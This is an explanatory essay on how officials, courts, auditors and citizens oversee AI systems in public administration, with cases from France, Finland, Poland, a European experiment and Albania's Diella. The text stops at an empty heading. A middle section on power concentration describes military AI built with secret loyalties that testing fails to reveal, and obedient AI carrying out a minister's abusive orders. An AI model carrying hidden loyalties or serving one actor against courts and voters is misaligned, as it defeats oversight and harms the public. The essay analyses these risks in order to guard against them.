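# Human and citizen oversight of AI systems that govern, and how to keep power from concentrating worldwide

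## What a governing AI is and how people can oversee it

A governing AI is an AI system that makes or largely determines decisions of public authority, from whether a household gets a housing allowance to what a national law says. Human oversight is the set of arrangements by which people watch such a system, stop it, correct it or set its limits. Officials, courts, auditors, elected bodies and members of the public can all do this work. Oversight has a technical side, whether people can actually change what the system does, and a political side, who those people are.

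### From advice to decision

AI can govern to different degrees, the weakest being when a system advises and a minister decides. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an AI adviser on 2 September 2026. It is made up of 32 specialised assistants, which analyse policies and laws, estimate their effects and make recommendations. The government had earlier announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). Whether such an adviser governs depends on how ministers treat it. It is a research service if they often reject its recommendations, but if they almost never do, it largely determines the decisions even though ministers still sign them.

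Scoring sits in the middle. France's family benefit offices, the Caf, pay 13.8 million households a month, and a statistical model gives each claimant a risk score every month. According to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the model looks for households that have received at least 600 euros too much over at least six months, using facts such as family make-up, income and the benefits a household draws. Claimants who have at least twice corrected their pre-filled income downwards, by more than 150 euros a month on average and without an official having verified the change, get a score 2.9 times as high. Inspectors receive a list ranked from the highest score down, but they may depart from it, and they also weigh other information and the day's travel route. In 2024 the previous version of the model prompted less than 1% of all the agency's checks,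 but 46% of its on-site inspections.

Twenty-five organisations want the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the scoring as discriminatory, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The agency concedes that its model selects poorer households more often than well-off ones. It says this is unavoidable because the benefits most prone to overpayment depend on income.

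At the far end, no person takes part in the decision. Finland's benefits agency, Kela, publishes a list of decisions it makes "without human input". Many are awards, such as child benefit, but some are refusals. For example, Kela automatically denies social assistance to an applicant who has sent no bank statements, if nothing else in the file prevents the denial. Kela uses fixed legal rules for these decisions and excludes machine learning, so this is a cautious kind of automation, at the edge of what most people would call AI. Each decision comes with a notice that it was automated and instructions for appealing.

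The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2026 the government committed to moving half of its sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. These systems carry out series of actions by themselves, and the government plans to use them "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. By May the cabinet had approved a first list of services and a training programme for 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

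### Gates and switches

People often call for a "human in the loop", but they use the phrase for very different things. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A quick way to tell which one an office has is to ask what would happen if the official stayed at home. Decisions would be held up if the official were in the loop, but would go out as usual if the official were on it.

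A small change in procedure can turn a gate into a switch, or the reverse. An official is a gate if the computer waits for approval before acting, and a switch if it acts unless the official objects within, say, an hour. A widely used scale of automation treats these as neighbouring steps, five and six, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because the official's silence blocks the decision in the first case and allows it in the second. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a binding Canadian federal directive requires a gate for the most consequential systems, with a human making the final decision at the two highest levels of impact.

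A person at a gate can act at only one moment, because nothing takes effect until they do. A person at a switch can act during the decision, after it or in advance. To see how gates and switches work together, suppose a ministry uses an AI system to decide 2,000 housing allowance applications a day.

- **The gate.** The system drafts every refusal, and a caseworker must sign it before it has any effect.
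- **The switch, during the decision.** The system grants allowances by itself but releases them at six each evening. Until then a supervisor can look through the day's batch and hold back any of them. If she looks at none, all of them go out. Although she may come to a case hours after the system has dealt with it, this still counts as "during", because what matters to Baum and Laux is whether she can step in before the decision takes effect.
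- **The switch, after the decision.** An auditor examines a sample of 300 decisions each month and discovers that the system has been treating back pay as regular income. She has the fault repaired, and later applicants get the right amount. Earlier applicants do not, unless somebody reopens their cases.
- **The switch, in advance.** Before the system starts work, the ministry lays down that it may grant up to 800 euros a month and may never refuse anyone without a signature. A year later the ministry looks at the results and revises both limits.

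Anticipatory oversight means setting such limits and later revising them. Baum and Laux count a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design. In anticipatory oversight, the ministry judges whether the range of decisions open to the system is acceptable, rather than whether one decision was. A limit set in advance can also create a gate, as the rule on refusals does here. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for sharing out humanitarian aid, has a real rule of this type. The system may queue cases for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own".

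Outsiders can also prompt corrections after the fact. Sweden's social insurance agency used a machine-learning model to pick people for benefit-fraud investigations. In November 2024, journalists revealed that it was disproportionately and wrongly flagging women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes, among others. Computer Weekly reported that the national data protection authority took up the matter in June 2025 and that the agency has since stopped using the model. By then, investigators had already visited some of the people it had flagged.

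A gate or a switch provides little oversight unless the person using it also has information, capacity and authority. If an official must click "approve" and always does so, the gate provides no oversight. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises this worry about Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit claims. Caseworkers formally have the last word, but if they depart from the tool's recommendation, they must justify it in writing to quality-assurance staff, perhaps with little time to do so. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI may also wear down the skills needed to check it.

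European law contains both ideas. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which is most naturally read as a call for human approval of each decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person who can stop the system may protect claimants better than one who approves each case perfunctorily. That seems right for 2,000 routine grants a day, but less clearly so for refusals, because a family may lose its home before the monthly audit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layers of oversight, with individual approval reserved for high-value decisions and vulnerable people, because approving every case is the strongest check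 but turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

### Assemblies and online channels

A citizens' assembly would bring people who are not officials into the oversight of the ministry. Its members are residents selected by lottery who hear evidence, deliberate, and then make recommendations or decisions. An assembly needs days or months for one subject, so it cannot review the evening batch, but it could decide which refusals always need a signature, then review the results after a year and change the rule. Its members would depend heavily on the experts and documents the organisers chose, which gives the organisers some influence over the outcome. Members would also need to know whether their decisions were binding or the ministry could ignore them.

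An e-democracy channel is an online route by which the public proposes, discusses or votes on public decisions. Anyone may use it at any time, so it is good at revealing problems that officials have missed. If fifty applicants report within a week that the system has misread their back pay, the ministry can learn of the problem before the monthly audit. But participants select themselves, so the loudest group may be far from typical. The ministry also has to check whether fifty messages come from fifty people and assign someone to answer them.

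### Which people?

Suppose now that the housing system does exactly what the minister tells it, reports truthfully on what it has done and stops the moment she asks. It is then about as correctable as an AI can be. A month before an election, she tells it to delay payments in districts that voted against her party, and by morning it has done so. Without the AI, hundreds of caseworkers would have had to carry out the same order, and some would have stalled, refused or called a newspaper. If a court or an independent auditor can see the instruction and reverse it, the arrangement may still be sound. If only the minister can, the public has no protection from her, even though the AI is fully under human control.

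*Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a military version of this, in which developers might train military AI to be loyal to a head of state instead of to the law, and that person could then use it to stage a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research group Forethought, pointed out in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025 that anyone who wants to launch a coup today needs a great many willing people, which limits what a leader can attempt. Hadshar also warned that government oversight of AI companies may only move the danger, because it makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs.

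### How power could concentrate, and why it might not

Power is concentrated when a small group makes the important decisions and nobody else, including voters and courts, can effectively check it or take its power away. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for the extreme case. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that group must use it to severely disempower most people, and the new order must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A monopoly that a regulator can still break up does not meet the third condition.

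One of the three routes to concentrated power that 80,000 Hours describes is seizing an institution, either a state or a company. Leaders of large undertakings have always needed the willing cooperation of many people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak). A small group with a large AI workforce might not need that cooperation. It could command military systems openly, hack them, or have secret loyalties built into them that testing fails to reveal. 80,000 Hours grants that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but that record comes from a time when every coup needed soldiers.

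Economic dependence is slower and may involve no illegal act. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive. If AI companies came to supply most of its revenue, that reason would weaken. In Hadshar's scenario for the United States, elections continue and candidates compete over who offers the best state handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. A few companies already make or own most of the necessary equipment. According to Stead and Hobbs, NVIDIA had 83% of the AI chip market in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

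The third route to concentrated power is damage to public understanding. Companies and governments may keep their most capable systems secret, or events may move too fast for anyone without such a system to follow. AI advisers may favour the firms that built them, and a cabinet that relies on one for analysis would have trouble noticing. 80,000 Hours calls this route the least studied of the three and doubts that it would be enough by itself. It still matters, because people who cannot see what is happening are unlikely to resist a seizure of power or a growing dependence.

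There are several reasons to expect power to stay dispersed. AI may speed up AI research less than some expect, in which case no developer would keep a long lead. Competition may give many groups access to similar systems. AI might also make direct democracy easier by helping to combine people's preferences. People who want to seize power may hesitate to rely on systems that could turn on them. Above all, nearly everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration of power, including most of the people who are powerful now, and they can use legislatures, courts and the press to defend themselves.

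That last argument is the strongest because it does not rest on a forecast about the technology. But it holds only if people can tell what is going on and some of them can act. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power "far from guaranteed" but likely enough to be very worrying.

### Five questions for any arrangement

Whether anyone can act depends on the details of each arrangement, in a job centre as much as in an international treaty. Five questions reveal those details.

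1. **Who oversees?** "A human" is too vague an answer. Caseworkers, ministers, shareholders and residents drawn by lot have different interests and different things to lose.
2. **At what moment?** A person who can act before a decision takes effect can spare the individual claimant. One who acts afterwards can usually help only the next.
3. **With what information?** An inspector who sees a score without the reasons for it can follow it or ignore it, but is badly placed to correct it.
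4. **With what binding power?** Others may have to carry out the overseer's decision, or they may be free to treat it as advice.
5. **Who can remove the overseer?** If the overseen can dismiss an overseer who displeases them, they have an easy means of capture, which is the steering of an oversight body by those it is meant to check. If nobody can, the public has no remedy when the overseer abuses the position.

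## Polish job centres and a European experiment on human checking

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help that person could get. A computer program worked out the profile from a short interview. A staff member called a client counsellor then accepted or changed the result, so formally each profile needed a person's approval, but counsellors rarely changed one. Sociologists could study the reasons closely because a court made the labour ministry release the scoring rules.

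*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the system as a simple set of fixed rules and points out that other researchers had mistaken it for AI. But many offices that use far more capable systems have the same arrangement, in which a machine recommends a decision and a busy official signs it.

### The interview and the points

More than two million people in Poland were out of work in 2012, when the ministry began planning the scheme, and there was little money to help them. In 2011, fewer than 13% had received training, subsidised work or any other active help. The law gave priority to groups such as the long-term unemployed, but about 90% of people on the register belonged to one of these groups, so local offices largely chose whom to help. The ministry wanted more control over those choices. It could not give the offices orders, because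 they belonged to local government, but it could propose new laws and supply the software.

The software used 24 questions. It filled in the answers to eight from the registration file, such as age, sex, education and time out of work. The counsellor asked the unemployed person the other 16 and matched each reply to a list of set answers. The ministry advised counsellors to keep that list hidden because it feared people would give whichever answers got them the most help.

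Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant that a person was less "employable". Being a woman added one point. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a total above 22 put someone in profile II and a total above 59, out of a maximum of 155, put them in profile III.

Suppose a woman says that she registered mainly to get health insurance (4 points), that she would not have come if she had insurance from somewhere else (4), and that the job centre ought to find her work (7). With the automatic point she has 16, and one more 7-point answer would move her from profile I to profile II. This sum leaves out the coefficients by which the real formula multiplied parts of the total. Much of her score reflects the designers' opinions about how an unemployed person should behave. Another question asked what people would do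 to improve their chances of finding a job. Willingness to work without a contract counted as a good sign, although Polish law requires employers to provide a written one.

The government's explanatory note to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, sets out what each profile allowed.

| Profile | Intended for | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | Active people who could probably find work themselves | Job offers; in justified cases also careers advice, training, vouchers or money to start a business |
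| II | People who needed intensive support | Almost everything the job centre had |
| III | People furthest from work and at risk of social exclusion | Special programmes, outsourced services, supported employment or a job in a social cooperative; in justified cases careers advice |

People in profile III got less help than their list offered, because local authorities seldom ran the programmes on it. They did keep their free health insurance without having to look for work, which suited some of them. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts about two-thirds of the unemployed in profile II and around 30% in profile III, whereas *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) puts profile II at 80% on average. A person who refused to be profiled lost unemployed status for 120 days the first time and for 270 days from the third refusal onwards.

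The law required job centres to match help to individual needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found in internal documents that the ministry had tuned the formula to produce groups of a chosen size. At first it aimed for 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people. The ministry did no statistical analysis of what the unemployed needed or how likely they were to find work. Counsellors were supposed to notice when the computer assigned somebody a profile that didn't fit their needs, but the designers had never tried to measure those needs.

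### How often counsellors changed the result

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers change. For the Polish scheme, the most common figure is 0.58%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, take it from a letter that the ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015, so it can cover only the early part of the scheme. AlgorithmWatch also cites early statistics, which put the rate at just under 1 in 100. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give an upper limit for corrections, "below 4 per cent". These figures are compatible, but the rate over all five years could have been several times higher than 0.58%.

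Counsellors knew that they could change a profile, and 49.3% of them had done so at least once. Accepting the computer's result required no explanation, but a counsellor who changed it had to type out a justification, as caseworkers who depart from Avola's advice must do. The software recorded the change where the ministry could see it, and a message highlighted in green reminded the counsellor of this. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

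Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves an average of 15 seconds or less for each of the sixteen questions. Many counsellors must have skipped questions or guessed the answers.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may have played a part, but a counsellor without it would still have had good reasons to click "accept". In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on staff under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and argues that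 earlier research focused too much on the limits of human thinking. If she is right, training on automation bias would have changed little in a Polish job centre, and dropping the written justification might have changed more.

Changing more profiles would not necessarily have helped the unemployed. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and their answers, which encouraged counsellors to act on suspicion. People had no separate way to appeal against the result.

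### What six changes in a thousand can fix

Suppose the computer makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. If counsellors change 0.58% of decisions, they change about 6. Even if all 6 changes are right, 14 errors remain.

That is the best case, because counsellors can also change a right decision to a wrong one. If *c* of the 6 changes correct an error and the rest introduce one, the number of errors left is 20 − *c* + (6 − *c*), or 26 − 2*c*. With 6 good changes, 14 errors remain. With 3 good and 3 bad changes, 20 remain, as many as if nobody had checked. With fewer than 3 good changes, the review leaves more errors than there were before it.

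The calculation depends on the override rate. At just under 4%, counsellors would change almost 40 decisions in 1,000, enough to correct all 20 errors if they picked the right cases. The arithmetic would then give no minimum number of missed errors, and somebody would have to look at the cases. The calculation depends just as much on the figure of 20, which is invented for the example. If the computer had made only 6 mistakes, 6 changes could have corrected them all. Careless reviewers would likely have a low override rate, but so would careful reviewers of an accurate system.

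It can also hide a good deal of human judgement. The list of 22 reasons why somebody might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-search and self-presentation skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Counsellors also had to decide whether "I would move abroad if the pay was good" counted as willingness to move abroad. Some chose their answers to steer the result, so they had no need to change the profile the computer produced.

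AlgorithmWatch found that the computer's decision was final in many areas, while elsewhere it was one part of a wider assessment and staff sometimes adjusted the outcome to suit the unemployed person. "Rubber-stamping" is therefore too simple a description. But these workarounds were a poor substitute for open correction, because the unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and the ministry could not learn from disagreements that were missing from its records.

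### How the scheme ended

People outside the job centres were mainly responsible for ending the scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, sued to obtain the scoring rules, and in 2016 an administrative court decided that they were public information. The national ombudsman took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled on 6 June 2018 that the minister could not settle the details of profiling by regulation. The Tribunal's summary of the ruling, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), shows that the judges objected largely on procedural grounds, because only a statute may determine what personal data the state collects for such a purpose. They struck down the provision and gave the government twelve months to respond. They also held that the lack of a separate appeal against a profile was constitutional, so unemployed people did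 not gain the right that would have helped them most in individual cases.

The government abolished profiling, partly because the job centres disliked it, although it could have kept it by moving the rules into a statute. In a 2016 survey of 327 offices, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. The Supreme Audit Office, which inspects public spending, found that many people had not understood the questions and that the closed lists of help made job centres less effective. Job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June 2019. According to Flaszyńska, they can still use a revised questionnaire and calculate its two scales the old way, but this is optional and no longer restricts anyone's help.

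For five years, counsellors could change an individual's profile, but they had no power over the formula, the target sizes of the groups or the short list of help for profile III. Courts, auditors and campaigners objected to those three things.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

Nobody can say how many of the Polish decisions were wrong, because nobody knows what the right ones would have been. An experiment can avoid this problem. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran a large one, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

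The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money (worth 4.30 euros), which grew to 300 units, and could then repay as much or as little as they liked. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant had worked and how much each had repaid.

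They used these results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers left gender and nationality out of the "fair" models, which lowered accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%.

Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. The advice included a grade for each characteristic, showing what had counted for or against an applicant. The researchers told those who received advice whether their model took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The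 professionals had a reason to choose carefully because their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

They largely ignored the advice. Even when the AI favoured one applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair models no more often than the discriminatory ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In the full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) calculate what this cost them.

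| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: units repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Loans: units repaid by the applicant the AI preferred | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the applicant the AI preferred | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. AI advice did not improve their results, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues note that this is now a common finding in research on AI advice.

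Although people did not follow the advice much, it still affected who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among those with a fair model, and turned into discrimination against women among those with a generic one. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. Their advice leaned the same way across thousands of choices, so a small influence on each one was enough to change the overall pattern.

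The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with AI as without it. Before the choices began, only 17% of them called an applicant's gender irrelevant. Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians, and the fair models did not remove this bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overruled the fair models in favour of the kind of applicant they liked, and followed the generic models more often when the advice matched their own preferences.

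The Polish counsellors hardly ever overruled the computer, while the professionals in the European experiment did so constantly, but neither result shows that people were finding the machine's mistakes. A regulator who judged human review only by how often people overruled the computer would have rated the professionals highly, even though they let a discriminatory model influence them and added biases of their own.

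The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants. Most were positive about using AI at work, particularly for analysing data, but less so for judging qualities such as how an applicant came across in an interview. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and complained that they never found out whether their choices had been good ones. Without that feedback, reviewers have no way of knowing when to trust the AI.

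Some features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to public offices. Adding up numbers is not much like a job, the sums of money were small, and no real person lost a home or a benefit. The professionals came from human resources and banking, and their pressures were quite different from those on a counsellor whose manager can inspect every change. The professionals also knew from the start whether their model might discriminate, which officials usually do not. The measured gains from following the AI may also be too high, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants that the professionals later judged and did not keep a separate group for testing.

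The professionals saw the same facts about each applicant that the generic models used, and nothing else. They could not telephone a referee or ask about a gap in employment. The experiment therefore tested people who had no extra knowledge about the applicants, so it is not surprising that they added little.

### What European law asks for

An agency can satisfy one of the two European rules on human involvement without satisfying the other. Whether the data protection rule, Article 22, applies depends on whether a human took part in the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight aimed at preventing or minimising risks to people's fundamental rights, so a human signature is not enough by itself.

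The Polish government described the counsellor as the person who took the final decision on a profile, and an agency could use the same description to argue that Article 22 did not apply. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this. Under their guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", and a token gesture is not enough. The consultation concedes that nobody has fully defined what makes human involvement meaningful, so it is unclear whether a four-minute interview and a click would qualify.

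Under a rule like Article 14, the agency would also have to give some reason to think that counsellors noticed when the formula treated women, disabled people or single mothers unfairly, and that they could do something about it. However, a points formula as simple as the Polish one might not count as AI under the AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Gaudeul and colleagues consider Article 14 a sound basis but say it still needs to be turned into practical steps. They emphasise continuous monitoring, review after a system has gone into use, and the ability to override its decisions.

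The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight "meaningful" if the person is actively involved in a way that improves decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. Nobody can call the Polish review effective in this sense, because the ministry had no measure of the outcomes the review was supposed to improve.

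### Does a human check make a bad system look safe?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by legitimising flawed systems. A government that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can reassure people who might otherwise have opposed it by promising that a human will always have the last word. If the human cannot catch the algorithm's errors, the public gets a system it would have rejected and no more protection than before. When something goes wrong, the agency can also blame the official who approved the decision. Critics call such token oversight "humanwashing", after "greenwashing". *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that human oversight may fail to protect people, and could even leave them worse off, unless somebody keeps checking that it works.

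The usual reply is that human review can succeed if it is well designed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of child welfare services, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Results were demonstrably better when staff could consider additional information and override the score. The institute adds that this is more feasible when people have training and experience in making such decisions without the machine. That condition may become harder to meet if Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are right that long use of AI wears down the skills needed to check it.

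The child welfare study and the Joint Research Centre's experiment conflict less than they seem to. When a reviewer and a machine disagree over a yes-or-no decision, overruling the machine helps only if the reviewer is right in more than half of those disagreements. A social worker who has spoken to a child's teacher may well be right that often. The professionals in the experiment, who had no information that the generic models lacked, were not. Whether review works therefore depends on what the reviewer knows and how accurate the machine is, and a law that only calls for "a human" doesn't guarantee either.

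Green's argument seems right about rules that only require a reviewer, since an agency can obey them with very little effort by doing what the Polish ministry did. The reply also seems right that this is avoidable. But even excellent review of individual cases would have left the worst feature of the Polish scheme in place. A perfectly informed counsellor with an hour for each person could have moved some people out of profile III, but could not have changed the ministry's decision about how large that group should be, or made job centres offer it more help. Correcting faults like these requires a different kind of overseer, with power over the scheme's design.

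### What reviewers need

Time is the easiest requirement to calculate and the one agencies are most tempted to cut. One Polish office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each. Spending twenty minutes on each of 60 people would have taken 20 hours of staff time a day instead of 7. An agency without enough staff for this could review fewer cases, but properly. It could choose those close to a threshold, where a single misunderstood answer changes the result, and add a random sample to catch mistakes elsewhere.

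Reviewers also need information that the machine did not have. In a job centre, that might come from a conversation where people explain in their own words why they turned down work. It helps if reviewers write down their own view before they see the machine's output, since otherwise it is hard to tell whether they have formed one. They should later find out what happened to the people they decided about. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would have addressed one of the main complaints in the interviews.

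A reviewer's authority includes the ability to act independently without fear of repercussions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's (2025) summary of the EU supervisor's paper. The Polish counsellors could change the system's result but were wary of doing so. Requiring written reasons only for overrides makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, but those reasons are also one of the few ways to detect a reviewer who is overruling a fair system out of prejudice, as many of the professionals did. An agency could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of all decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the system, so that disagreeing would take no extra work.

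None of this proves that reviewers are catching errors. The most direct test is to plant some. Suppose an agency adds 50 cases with known mistakes to a month's work, without telling the reviewers which ones, and removes them before they can affect anybody. If the reviewers catch 15, their detection rate is 30%. At that rate, if 1,000 real decisions contained 20 errors, the reviewers would probably catch about 6 and miss 14. With only 50 planted cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 44%, so the agency would need to repeat the test before relying on the figure.

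The agency would also have to plant correct decisions and count how many the reviewers wrongly reject, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The planted mistakes must also resemble real ones. Reviewers who spot a birth date in the wrong century may still miss that a formula treats single mothers unfairly. The team that runs the system should not choose the mistakes, because it has an interest in an easy test and may share the blind spots that produced the real errors.

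## Albania's AI minister

When Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented his new cabinet on 11 September 2025, he introduced an AI system called Diella, the Albanian word for sun. He said it would take all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for government contracts, and that this would make the tenders "100-percent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025). By November 2026, Rama was saying that a person would still decide, and work on the new procurement software was only about to start.

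Albanians have reason to want an official who cannot take a bribe. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures showing that prosecutors had brought corruption cases against 30 former high officials and that courts had convicted 10 officials. Transparency International ranks Albania 91st out of 182 in its index of perceived corruption.

### From help desk to cabinet

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where residents apply for official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's computer systems, developed Diella with Microsoft. Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. It had helped issue 36,600 documents by September 2025, according to official figures reported by Dawn.

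Diella's promotion rests on one sentence in a presidential decree. On 12 September 2025 President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister, and Article 2 of the decree also made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'", as translated in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) translates the same passage as "virtual minister". Neither version gives the AI any power. Three days later Begaj appointed sixteen ministers, and Diella was not one of them. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

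On 18 September the government played parliament a three-minute speech by the avatar. The script included the line that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*.

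### Two court cases

Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, DW explains. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj argued that a minister must answer to citizens, which no algorithm can do. Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of both decrees. They objected that the president had created a new ministerial structure, given Rama a responsibility with no basis in law and bypassed the safeguards for appointing ministers.

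The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its statement, which appears in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), deals mainly with whether the judges could hear the case. They found that the disputed wording affected only the prime minister, so it was not a general rule they could review. They also found that the 39 members could not bring a case about a conflict between branches of the state, because they were not a party to one. Finally, they found that there was no appointment to review, because Diella was not a real office-holder.

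The full judgment followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a computer program without legal capacity and said it was not a ministry, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

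Rama kept his decree, but the ruling leaves little of the original promise. The court held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is accountable for them. Under that ruling, an official must answer for every contract, whatever the software recommends. The public at least knows that Rama is responsible for Diella itself. But he also leads the ministries that spend much of the money, so he would control the system meant to keep their spending honest.

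The other case concerns Diella's face and voice, which belong to the actor Anila Bisha. She says she signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use them for one year, and only for the e-Albania assistant, and that nobody told her about the ministerial role. She is suing the cabinet, AKSHI, Rama and the private company that helped produce the avatar for €1 million. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the government considers the claim baseless. A hearing on whether to suspend the use of her image was due on 23 February 2026. Elton Peppo, a law professor in Tirana, sees the dispute mainly as one about personal data, because Albanian law protects a person's image and voice against uses outside the agreed purpose.

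### What Diella does in procurement

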